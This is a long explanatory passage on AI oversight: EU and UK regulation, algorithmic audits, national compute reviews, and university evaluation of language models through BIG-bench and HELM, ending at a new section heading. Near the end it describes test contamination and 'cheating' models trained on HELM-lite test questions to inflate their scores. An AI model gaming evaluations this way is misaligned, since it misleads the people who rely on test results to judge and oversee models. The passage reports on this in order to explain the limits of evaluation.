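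The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 followed the EU's existing approach to regulating products such as toys and machinery. It sorted AI systems by their intended use and classified recruitment software as high-risk. Before selling such software, its provider would have to carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the product meets the law's requirements, such as those for data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For recruitment software, the provider would do this check itself. National authorities could later demand the documentation, the data and, where necessary, the source code.

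In the insurer's case, the software's provider would have had to check it for bias before any women applied. But a company that assesses its own product has a reason to interpret the requirements leniently, and the authorities would need enough engineers to detect this. The draft also barely addressed models like GPT-3, which have no single intended use. A developer could sell access to such a model without deciding whether customers would use it to write poems or sort job applications.

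The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, gives the European Commission stronger powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can inspect a company's premises, require the company to explain its algorithms and give access to them, and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. These companies must also pay for an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) cites the Act as evidence that auditing had developed from a research idea into a "regulatory mandate".

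The Commission needed technical staff to use these powers, so in April 2023 it opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville. The centre is part of the Joint Research Centre, which had also run AI Watch. Its data scientists and other specialists help the Commission examine platforms' algorithms and the evidence companies submit. The EU then had a public team of technical inspectors backed by legal powers more than six months before Britain opened its AI Safety Institute. However, the centre's main task was to examine risks on platforms, such as the spread of illegal content. The Digital Services Act did not cover the insurer's hiring software or give the Commission a general right to test language models.

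### Access, protection and payment for outside auditors

A law that requires an audit does not guarantee a good one. Raji and colleagues compared auditing arrangements in fields including finance, food and medicine to find out what makes outside scrutiny effective. They found that an audit may be no better than a company auditing itself if the company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may see, and little happens afterward.

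Two recruitment companies had already bought audits of this kind. HireVue, which sells software for interviewing and assessing job applicants, hired the consulting firm ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped decide what questions its academic auditors would ask.

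Evidence from other industries suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the companies they audited. Other studies found that car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and that supply-chain auditors are more lenient towards factories they have inspected before. Raji and colleagues therefore suggested that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

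They considered lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. Every auditing scheme they surveyed gave auditors some confidential information, so they did not accept trade secrets as a reason to refuse all access. An auditor could test a model without receiving a copy of it, and the published report could leave out sensitive details. They cited NIST's face recognition testing as an example of an evaluation that protected developers' software.

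Researchers who try to collect data without companies' permission also face legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation, faced legal threats over its research on Instagram. US researchers had worried that collecting data in breach of a website's terms could violate an anti-hacking law. By 2021, court decisions had greatly reduced this risk, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, but companies could still block researchers' accounts or redesign their pages.

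Raji and colleagues wanted professional standards that would help define when auditors deserve legal protection. They preferred accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. They also wanted journalists, law firms and public interest groups to be eligible, not only academics. Auditors who sold a company's secrets or misused its data could lose their accreditation. An oversight board would set the rules, and a national system for reporting incidents would help auditors decide what to investigate.

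Some of these goals can conflict. An auditor who works with one company for years learns its systems but may become too friendly with its staff, while a new auditor needs time to learn the systems. Detailed rules can make audits more consistent, but they can also encourage auditors to fill in checklists without looking for problems the rules do not mention. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was selective and that measures that work separately may have different effects when combined.

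Britain hoped that private companies would do much of the auditing. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2021 plan by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, for an "AI assurance" industry led by the private sector. Its firms would check AI systems and give customers evidence that the systems were trustworthy. The plan fitted the government's policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, many of which could not quickly hire enough specialists.

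The Ada Lovelace Institute also supported a market for audits, but wanted regulators to be able to order an audit from a firm they had approved. An insurer that could choose any firm would have a reason to pick one that tests only whether changing an applicant's first name affects the applicant's score. Regulators could prevent this by setting the scope of the audit or assigning the firm themselves.

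### The dispute with frontier testing

In 2023, as governments became more interested in testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, advocates of auditing objected that such tests neglect people whom AI is already harming. Someone denied a job interview by an algorithm gains nothing from testing whether a model could help build a weapon. Governments have few AI specialists, and engineers assigned to possible future disasters cannot inspect systems used for hiring, policing or welfare. Tests by experts may also overlook the concerns of people who never chose to use AI but are affected by its decisions.

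They also objected that governments often had no power to act on the results and had to rely on developers' goodwill. Raji and colleagues had already given an example of why goodwill might not be enough. Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved essential to its product plans.

People who wanted frontier testing replied that audits of particular uses can miss risks in the model itself. An employment regulator that examines the insurer's software has no reason to ask whether the language model inside it could help a criminal break into a computer network. Complaints also come too late if the harm is a large-scale attack. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model privately, and there may be no company for a regulator to inspect.

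Inspecting each use separately can also be inefficient. If 500 companies build products on the same model, 500 audits might each find a small problem without anyone noticing that the problems share a cause. According to Ritchie and colleagues, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased concern in Britain that regulating AI only at the point of use might not be enough.

The objection about enforcement concerns the law, not what testers look for. A government can give a capability test legal force, and a bias audit can lack it, as Gender Shades did. The objection about priorities is harder to answer, because time and money are limited and harms such as unfair hiring are already happening. But more audits of hiring software would not show whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so a government worried about both needs both kinds of test.

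Gender Shades belongs partly to each side. Buolamwini and Gebru were concerned about people whom AI was already affecting, but they tested a general component that companies sold to many customers, without examining how any customer used it. The defect they found could have reached the public through any of those customers.

### The EU's power to evaluate models

The final version of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, keeps the category of high-risk uses and adds duties for developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers must document these models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has capabilities that could create such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's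 training used.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if a developer's documents do not show whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the law's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

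If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The British and American institutes of 2023 had none of these powers.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and safety. The Commission could therefore test whether a powerful model would help with a cyberattack and, if the possible harm were widespread enough, whether it might spread discrimination through the products built on it. National authorities would still have to find out how the insurer used its software and whether a particular woman should have had an interview.

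## National reviews of computing power in Britain and the United States

An inspector who obtains the weights of a large language model still needs computers that can run it and colleagues who know how to use them. In early 2023, few public researchers had both. They could test a company's model through the same access as its customers, but a researcher usually has to run the model on a machine she controls to find out which of its internal parts produce a dangerous answer. She has to train two versions and compare them to find out whether different training data would have prevented the answer.

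Between 2021 and 2023, advisers to the British government, the US Congress and the OECD studied the shortage of public computing power. They mostly treated it as a problem for science and economic growth, though people testing AI could also have used public computers.

### Britain's Future of Compute review

In 2021 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, reported that Britain had no coordinated approach to large-scale computing. Public bodies bought computers separately and shared them too little, so the office called for a group to oversee the whole system. In June 2022 the government asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice president of research at Google, to lead a fuller review. The press release, *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review*, presented the review as part of a plan to make Britain "a science and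 technology superpower".

For the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published on 6 March 2023, Ghahramani and four other experts had to work out what computing power Britain would need over the next decade, find cost-effective ways to provide it, and explain how it would serve the government's wider strategy. They found that Britain had 1.3 percent of the world's computing capacity in November 2022, and its best public machine, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th. In 2005 Britain had been level with Japan and behind only the United States.

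The panel took its rankings from the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by their scores on a standard mathematical test. This test is a poor guide to AI capacity. Italy's Leonardo computer scored 175 petaflops on it (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), but the panel put the machine's "AI performance" at 10,000 petaflops, a measure that allows chips to use less precise numbers.

A count of AI chips is more informative, because developers train large models on *accelerators*, chips specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs. British researchers had access to 984 of Nvidia's A100 accelerators, spread over three public systems. Leonardo had about 14,000, and the technology company Meta was using 21,400. When researchers from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind needed 850,000 chip-hours for a chemistry project, they used a German supercomputer. The 984 British chips would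 have taken about five weeks to do the work, if they were as fast as the German ones and nobody else used them.

The panel made ten recommendations:

1. publish a ten-year vision in 2023 and a roadmap by spring 2024
2. set up a national coordinating body
3. help more researchers and businesses to use compute
4. build an *exascale* computer, capable of 10^18 operations a second, by 2026
5. make public computing easier to reach through the cloud
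6. increase compute for AI research immediately
7. reduce the environmental cost
8. train, attract and keep skilled staff
9. give guidance on security
10. work with international partners

The sixth recommendation included an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 of the best accelerators, which the panel wanted by summer 2023. Academics and companies would use it for both small experiments and large training runs. The panel also wanted skilled staff to support them. Software engineers were leaving universities because of low pay and short contracts, and users cited a lack of skills more often than any other obstacle.

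The government responded in the same month, when the Chancellor announced about £900 million for an exascale computer, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. The trade body techUK, in *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*, described the money as covering both exascale and AI computing. Neither account shows how much of it would pay for the 3,000 accelerators.

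### What 3,000 accelerators could do

Suppose each accelerator has a top speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly that of an A100, and averages 40 percent of it. In one day, or 86,400 seconds, the cluster would perform:

3,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 operations

At that rate, the cluster could train GPT-3 in ten days. The table compares this with three other jobs. French researchers trained BLOOM, a language model, on 384 A100s over four months. For a frontier training run, the table uses 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, because GPT-4's figure is secret. The last column assumes that other users need three-quarters of the cluster.

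| Job | Whole cluster | A quarter of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-3 | 10 days | 40 days |
| Train BLOOM | 16 days | 2 months |
| Train a model with 10^25 operations | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| Match one month of work on Meta's 21,400 accelerators | 7 months | 2.4 years |

British academics could therefore have trained models like those of 2020 but could not have kept up with the leading companies. Anthropic had suggested that the US public sector would need about 100,000 accelerators to compete with those companies. A cluster of that size could finish the 10^25 run in about ten days.

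Running a finished model takes much less compute. Eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of weights, and 3,000 could hold 375 copies. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six in training. If testers ask 100,000 questions and each question and answer takes 1,000 tokens, the model performs:

100,000 × 1,000 × 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10^19 operations

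That is about 1/9,000 of the compute used to train it. Eight accelerators could finish the test in less than two days, even at a tenth of their top speed.

So the cluster would have been large enough to test frontier models, provided that companies supplied them. The panel suggested that companies could use public systems to share their models securely with selected users. A university team could then have studied a model's internal workings without the company publishing the weights. But the panel gave the idea only part of a sentence and left it out of its ten recommendations.

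### The US National AI Research Resource

Congress had ordered a similar study in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the law that also gave NIST its AI mandate. In June 2021, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation appointed the 12-member National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force, with equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. The task force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) set out a plan for the resource.

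The task force proposed a website through which researchers and students could get computing time, data, software and technical help from many suppliers, instead of relying on one giant computer. Universities, non-profit organisations and small companies could use it. One federal agency would oversee the resource, and an independent organisation would run it from day to day.

The estimated cost was 2.6 billion dollars over six years. Most of it, 2.25 billion, would buy the computing and other resources, in three rounds of 750 million to keep the equipment up to date. The organisation running the resource would need 55 to 65 million dollars a year, and outside evaluators of its performance would need another 5 million. Congress would have to approve the money.

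The American plan gave more attention to trustworthy AI than the British one. The task force made trustworthy AI one of four goals, alongside innovation, a more diverse workforce and greater research capacity. Users would get access to testbeds and testing tools, and the task force expected the resource to support research on auditing, evaluation, bias and AI safety. The task force also wanted an ethics board to help set criteria for judging research proposals by their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Sensitive data would stay in a separate secure zone.

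These measures would have helped a university group develop a better test for bias, and might have stopped another from misusing medical records. They would not have given either group the right to examine a company's model. The ethics board would have judged projects that used the public resource, but the largest training runs took place on private computers.

### The OECD's guidance on national plans

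Ministers who wanted to follow these examples first had to know how much computing power their country had. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) warned that no country had sufficient data on its AI computing capacity or a targeted plan for it. The OECD advised governments to consider three things:

- *capacity*: how much compute is available, and who uses it
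- *effectiveness*: whether people have the skills and access to use it well
- *resilience*: whether the supply is secure, sustainable and sufficiently under national control

A ministry might find, for example, that its universities had 2,000 accelerators but that half sat idle because there were too few engineers to run them. Hiring engineers would then do more good than buying another 1,000 accelerators. Or it might find that its researchers relied on one foreign cloud company, which could raise prices or withdraw the service.

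The British review shows that the figures available for planning a national computer were poor and inconsistent. The panel wrote that the compute needs of the largest AI models had grown 10 billion times in ten years, but also that frontier use was doubling every six months, which would multiply it only about a million times in ten years. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, had told the panel that training compute had grown 55 million times in 12 years.

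The OECD's main concern was that countries without enough compute would miss out on productivity and growth. The three co-chairs of its expert group came from the British government, Anthropic (Jack Clark) and Nvidia, which sells accelerators. According to The Living Library, the OECD has since worked with Oxford researchers on a method for estimating where the world's public cloud compute is. These estimates could show which countries are able to host a large training run, but not who is training models there or which models they are training.

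### The proposal to report large training runs

The British panel dealt with the risks of AI in one short passage. It suggested that the government "may wish to consider" ethics and safety oversight for research that could have dangerous uses, and that it could fund research into how to verify what people use large amounts of compute for. None of the panel's ten recommendations required either measure, partly because the government had asked what computing power Britain needed and not what companies should have to disclose.

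In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues welcomed the AI Research Resource but thought the panel had missed an opportunity to recommend that the government also control risky uses of compute. Whittlestone had by then moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Two of the others worked at GovAI, one at Cambridge and one at OpenAI. GovAI published the reply with a notice that it gave the five researchers' views, not the organisation's.

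Advocates of compute governance argued that compute is easier to govern than algorithms or data, which someone can copy in minutes without leaving a trace. Accelerators are physical objects that an inspector can count, and a few companies own most of the large clusters. Very few projects use enough compute to train a frontier model, so the government could supervise those and leave everyone else alone.

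They made four suggestions. First, researchers who wanted a large share of the AI Research Resource would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or let outsiders review their work. A student who needed eight accelerators for a week would face no extra checks, but a team that wanted 1,000 for two months might have to explain what its model could do and how the team would protect the weights.

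Second, companies would report any training run above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for such a run. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested starting with a voluntary trial. Unlike an estimate from a published paper, a report could reach officials before training starts, giving them months to find testers and agree on access.

Third, companies that rent out computing power would have to verify the identity of customers who wanted very large amounts of it for AI, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Providers might check customers against a blacklist or ask whether the work could contribute to human rights abuses.

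The fourth suggestion was that the government arrange for academics to use companies' frontier models through an API. A public computer is valuable partly because academics can use it to scrutinise such models, but API access would have allowed this more directly. It would also have been much cheaper than training a rival model, as the figures for GPT-3 show. However, researchers studying a model's internal workings would still have needed its weights and a computer to run them.

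Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently written that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. This suggests a voluntary trial could have had at least one participant. In October 2023, a US presidential order required developers to report their largest runs.

### The case against these controls

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A company could train a small model on biological data, giving it abilities that a much larger chatbot lacks, and not have to report it. Another company might have to report a huge model that only forecasts the weather. Officials also can't learn from the number of operations how the developer will use the model or protect it from theft. Supporters can reply that officials would use reports only to decide which models to examine, and would still test a model before deciding whether it was dangerous.

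Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose a government sets it at 10^25 operations, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match the first models above the threshold with 1.25 × 10^24 operations and would not have to report. The government could lower the threshold, but more companies would then have to report, and the promise to leave everyone else alone would be harder to keep. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model runs, which a count of training operations leaves out.

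Customer checks don't cover companies that own their data centres, including some of the largest AI developers, because they have no provider to check them. A customer might also be able to avoid the checks by renting smaller clusters from several providers, although this would be inconvenient because accelerators that train one model together need very fast connections. Honest customers could have reason to object too. Google and Microsoft both rent out computers and sell AI models, so a start-up might have to describe its plans to a competitor.

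Britain also had the problem that companies trained most of the largest models abroad. A strict British rule might have led a developer to train its next model in another country, and Britain would have lost investment without making anyone safer. British officials would have needed either an agreement with the United States or some power over companies that wanted to sell their models in Britain.

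A licence requirement could also protect the companies that already lead the field, because they can pay for lawyers and withstand months of delay more easily than a new competitor can. Altman's support for government oversight and the OpenAI researcher's signature on the reply are consistent with this concern, but they don't show that either person acted to limit competition.

Extra conditions on the AI Research Resource would have applied to academics whose largest possible project was far behind the frontier, while a company with seven times as many accelerators had no such conditions. This is a good reason not to start with public researchers, but a weaker reason to have no conditions at all, because academics can also do dangerous work with small specialised models.

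The objections about cost and competition apply mainly to licences. A company might spend a few days preparing a report, and would not need permission to continue. The main weakness of reporting was that officials would have needed skilled staff to understand the reports and protect the secrets in them, and in March 2023 the British government had no such team.

### The two research resources by 2026

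A bill in the 2023–2024 US Congress cited the American task force's recommendation but did not become law. The task force had also suggested a pilot that could begin while Congress considered the full plan. The National Science Foundation started one in January 2024, with help from other agencies and technology companies, and in 2025 it invited bids to run a permanent operations centre.

Britain built its resource later than the panel had wanted. The £250 million first stage paid for two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, according to Salmon (2026) in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. Isambard-AI is Britain's fastest computer. According to Olson (2026) in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, it officially started in July 2025 and ranks 15th in the world.

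The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put the resource's speed at 21 "AI exaflops". That is nominally about 23 times the top speed of 3,000 A100s, but the real advantage is probably smaller because suppliers often quote AI speeds for less precise arithmetic. The government promised more than £1 billion to reach 420 exaflops by 2030.

Cambridge received part of the expansion early. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced £36 million to increase capacity there sixfold by spring 2026. Dawn had already supported more than 350 projects, including work on cancer vaccines. In November 2026 the government published the first official evaluation of the resource, by the consultancy London Economics.

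The exascale computer took longer. Salmon recounts that Labour ministers and their Conservative predecessors argued at length over whether anyone had set aside money for a new machine in Edinburgh. In the 2025 roadmap, the government committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer there and planned to open it in 2027, a year after the panel's deadline for exascale.

The roadmap divides users of the AI Research Resource by purpose, with one track for general use and another for national scientific missions. The government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, have guaranteed shares. By contrast, Whittlestone and colleagues wanted tiered access, in which researchers would face more scrutiny as they used more compute.

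British researchers also have a new reason to want their own computing power. Olson reports that in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. A tester in London who relied on an API could have lost access in the middle of a study. But a public cluster would have helped her only if she already had the model's weights. The gap between public and private computing is also likely to grow. In the roadmap, the government expects demand for compute at the frontier to increase 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, while it plans to make its own resource 20 times larger.

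## University evaluation of large language models

In August 2021, researchers at Stanford University warned that academics could neither build the most capable AI models nor fully examine the ones that companies built. Public supercomputers were one answer to this problem. Even without them, universities could still afford to test finished models.

### The Stanford report of 2021

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model". More than 100 people wrote it. They had started in March 2021 as an informal group interested in computing, law, healthcare, ethics and economics, and the group became Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

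Bommasani and colleagues worried that flaws in one foundation model could spread to many products, because developers were adapting almost all the best language software from a few models, such as Google's BERT. The group wanted documented test results for each foundation model, similar to the data sheets for metals and plastics. A steel company can tell customers how much load its steel will bear without knowing whether they will make bridges or forks.

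In the 2010s, AI researchers increasingly published their code and data, which let others repeat their experiments. GPT-3 reversed this trend because OpenAI kept the model on its own machines. Academics could train smaller models and use scaling laws to estimate a larger one's accuracy. But the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt had appeared only in large models, so nobody could study it in a small one. If a company did release a model, researchers could look for defects such as bias, but they might not learn how to design a model without them.

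Bommasani and colleagues argued that universities had different incentives from companies. Drug companies have little reason to develop malaria treatments for people who cannot pay, and technology companies may neglect poor people for the same reason. Universities already employed economists, lawyers and ethicists. The group wanted academics to help design foundation models from the start, because an audit comes after the developer has made the main decisions. It suggested that governments pay for the necessary computers, as they had paid for the Hubble Space Telescope.

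### BIG-bench

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) describes BIG-bench, a set of about 200 tests contributed by more than 400 people. Researchers anywhere could submit a test to a public code repository, where others reviewed it.

Larger models generally did better, but even the largest did poorly compared with human experts. Scores rose steadily with model size on some tasks, but on others, often those with several steps, they stayed low and then jumped. A forecaster who had tested only small models would not have predicted these jumps, though some may have come from scoring rules that gave no credit for nearly correct answers.

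BIG-bench covered whatever its contributors chose to submit, and most of its tasks measured only accuracy. CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) was more systematic. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first listed what people might use language models for and what they might want from them, then chose tests to cover as much of the list as they could.

### HELM's grid of scenarios and metrics

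A *scenario* in HELM combines a task, a type of text and a language. One scenario is deciding whether English film reviews are favourable. HELM has 16 core scenarios, which include answering questions, summarising news and detecting abusive comments. The researchers measured up to seven things in each.

| Metric | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right |
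| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with typos and other changes to the text |
| Fairness | Whether accuracy falls when the text uses another dialect or mentions another group |
| Bias | Whether the model's writing leaves groups out or links them to stereotypes |
| Toxicity | How often its writing is abusive |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing it needs |

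This makes 112 combinations for each model, and the researchers measured 98. Most of the others made no sense to measure, such as abusive language when a model only picks answer A, B, C or D. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and reproducing copyrighted text.

Before HELM, models were hard to compare because developers had used different tests. On average, researchers had tested each model on 17.9 percent of HELM's 16 core scenarios, or about three. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common. CRFM tested 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the average to 96.0 percent. Technical problems with particular models prevented full coverage.

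### Three scores for film reviews

The film-review scenario uses reviews from the website IMDB. Nine of the leading models got about 95 percent of the reviews right, so a buyer in 2022 would have had little reason to prefer one of them over another on accuracy alone. GLM, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, was narrowly first with 95.5 percent.

The models differed much more in calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 70 percent each, about 700 of them are correct. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted each model's answers by probability into ten equal groups. They compared each group's average probability with its share of correct answers, then averaged the ten gaps. The average gap was 18 percentage points for GLM and 35 for BLOOM, though the two models were about equally accurate.

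The probabilities must have been mostly too low. GLM's answers were correct 95.5 percent of the time, so even if it had given every answer a probability of 100 percent, it would have been only 4.5 points too high on average. If a company had asked its staff to check every answer with a probability below 80 percent, staff using BLOOM could have spent much of their time checking correct answers.

To measure robustness, the researchers added typos to the reviews and made other small changes that did not affect the meaning. A model scored well only if it classified every version of a review correctly. GLM lost 1.7 points. GPT-NeoX, an open model that had ranked second for accuracy, fell from 94.8 to 91.2 percent and dropped out of the top ten.

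The researchers also used reviews that people had rewritten to reverse their meaning, and therefore the correct answer, for example by turning praise for the acting into a complaint. GLM's accuracy fell from 95.6 percent on the originals to 86.9 percent, about three times as many mistakes. GLM may have been relying on words that had little to do with the reviewer's opinion, which could not be seen from its accuracy on the originals.

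Liang and colleagues concluded that no single ranking could suit every user. A company that wants software for mobile phones may care most about efficiency, while a hospital may care more about calibration. HELM nevertheless ranked models by their average *win rate*, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023). A model's win rate is the share of comparisons with other models in which it scores higher, so it depends on which other models are included. If CRFM added ten weak models, the leading models' win rates would rise even though those models had not changed.

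### The effect of standard prompts

CRFM normally gave every model the same five worked examples before each question. It ran each test three times, with different examples each time, and used at most 1,000 questions per test. CRFM kept the prompts plain because it wanted models to respond well to ordinary language.

The way testers present a question can change which model scores higher. They can show a model all the possible answers together, or present each answer separately and see which one the model assigns the highest probability. They can also adjust these probabilities to account for the probability the model assigns each answer without the question. The table shows two models' scores on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

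| How testers presented the answers | Meta's OPT | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separately, with adjusted probabilities | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The two models score about the same when testers present the answers separately, but Anthropic's model is almost 39 points ahead when the answers are presented together. Using the same method for every model makes a test repeatable, but that method can still favour one model. An official who reads that one model beat another would therefore need to know how the testers asked the questions.

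### Costs and company goodwill

CRFM sent the models 17.4 million queries. It put the cost of the commercial services at $38,001, although its listed costs for individual models total $43,230. The open models took about 19,500 hours of chip time, which would cost another $39,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A university could therefore test many of the leading models for less than $100,000 in computing, while training one could cost millions. This estimate excludes salaries, which could add substantially to the cost because the HELM paper has 50 authors.

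CRFM relied on companies for access to many of the models. Ten of the 30 models were open, so anyone could download their weights. Another 17 were available through an API, and the companies that sold them gave CRFM free credits. The other three were closed to the public, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia let CRFM test them. Liang and colleagues thank Jack Clark and Dario Amodei among the people at Anthropic who helped. They acknowledge that CRFM used its relationships with developers to get access, which a less prominent university might not have been able to do.

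To find out whether models would reproduce copyrighted books, the researchers gave them opening passages and checked how closely the continuations matched the original. Because a model may copy the text only occasionally, they would ideally have requested many continuations of each passage, but their limited free credits covered only one.

Google helped fund HELM, but CRFM could not get access to Google's PaLM and LaMDA models. Nothing required Google or any other company to cooperate. A company could also change a model during the tests without telling anyone. CRFM recorded when it sent each query, but had to assume that the models stayed the same.

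### What the researchers could not see

Because CRFM could not look inside most of the models, it chose metrics that required only a model's answers and their probabilities. It left out interpretability, which concerns how a model works internally, and privacy, which cannot be measured without knowing how the developer built the model. Some of the best models were among the least documented. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90 percent of its accuracy comparisons with other models, but CRFM did not know how many parameters the model had.

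The researchers also could not tell how many of their questions were in the models' training data. This problem, called *test contamination*, had also affected some of GPT-3's scores. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of new questions, but has memorised the answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test from its training data. It gets those 200 right, plus 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68 percent. It would then score higher than a better model that got 65 percent with none of the questions in its training data.

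The developers of BLOOM and GPT-NeoX had published their training data, but most companies had not. For most models, CRFM could therefore flag only the cases that developers had disclosed.

Public tests make contamination more likely. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) presents "cheating" models deliberately trained on the test questions from all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM. A developer could do the same in secret, or accidentally by collecting text from the internet. BIG-bench's organisers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers could find the files and remove them from training data, but this works only if developers choose to look for the string.

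CRFM could not test models that companies kept secret. Liang and colleagues asked how anyone could test them if companies did not have to disclose that the models existed. Only a government could require that disclosure, so universities could not solve the problem themselves.

HELM also covered few dangerous capabilities. In its disinformation test, models wrote headlines supporting claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and messages meant to divide social groups. Paid online workers rated some of the results. The researchers advised treating these results as a lower bound, because a skilled propagandist might get better results from the models. HELM did not test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its plain prompts were better suited to comparing products than to finding the worst a model could do, which specialist evaluators were starting to attempt.

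### Universities as standing evaluators

Universities can make good permanent evaluators because they usually don't sell the models they test, and their researchers can build a reputation by publishing unwelcome results. They can also publish their test materials. CRFM released every prompt and answer along with its software, so a company that disputed a score could look up the questions its model got wrong. NIST keeps its face recognition photographs secret, so outsiders have to take more of its work on trust.

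A university could limit contamination by keeping some questions secret, publishing the rest and regularly replacing the secret ones. That would take more work, and the university, like NIST, would have trouble hiding questions from companies that run their own models.

Universities are not fully independent of industry either. In December 2025, CRFM released a ranking of models on Arabic tests that it had built with the company Arabic AI. Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard* reports that the company's own model came first. The ranking may still have been fair, since a company that specialises in Arabic might well have the best model. Outsiders could also check the result because CRFM released all the requests and responses, according to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025). In June 2026, CRFM added a correction about a software bug. Still,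 buyers have more reason to trust a test that the winner did not help to build.

Academic testing can also be too slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after CRFM published HELM, and the paper's journal version appeared the following year. CRFM kept adding models to its website in the meantime, but the leading models change quickly. By Epoch AI's measure, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since has been just over three months. If a university takes a year to design a test, run it and get the results through peer review, other models will probably have overtaken the ones it ranked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that AI has advanced faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating it.

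More frequent testing requires steady funding. Repeating the 2022 tests every three months would have cost about $330,000 a year in computing at the same prices, not including salaries. Research grants often pay for new ideas, so it can be hard to fund engineers who keep an old test running. Researchers have looked for ways to make testing cheaper, such as using fewer questions.

CRFM ran HELM for three and a half years and, with other researchers, extended it to images, audio and medicine (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*). Since 1 June 2026, volunteers have maintained the software when they have time, and they will not add new evaluations to the rankings. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* mentions the maintainers' "lack of bandwidth" but does not say whether money was a problem.

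Anyone can still download HELM's software and test a model. The 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest, and researchers can no longer reproduce all of them. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002, for example, though researchers can still download OPT's weights and test it again.

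## Tests for dangerous capabilities and the first outside evaluators

A model can have a high average score on tests like HELM's and still cause serious harm in rare cases. For example, a chatbot that answers 9,999 questions well but gives one person working instructions for an attack has an excellent average. In 2022 and 2023, AI companies and a small non-profit team began checking models for dangerous abilities before release.

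### Predictable progress and unpredictable abilities

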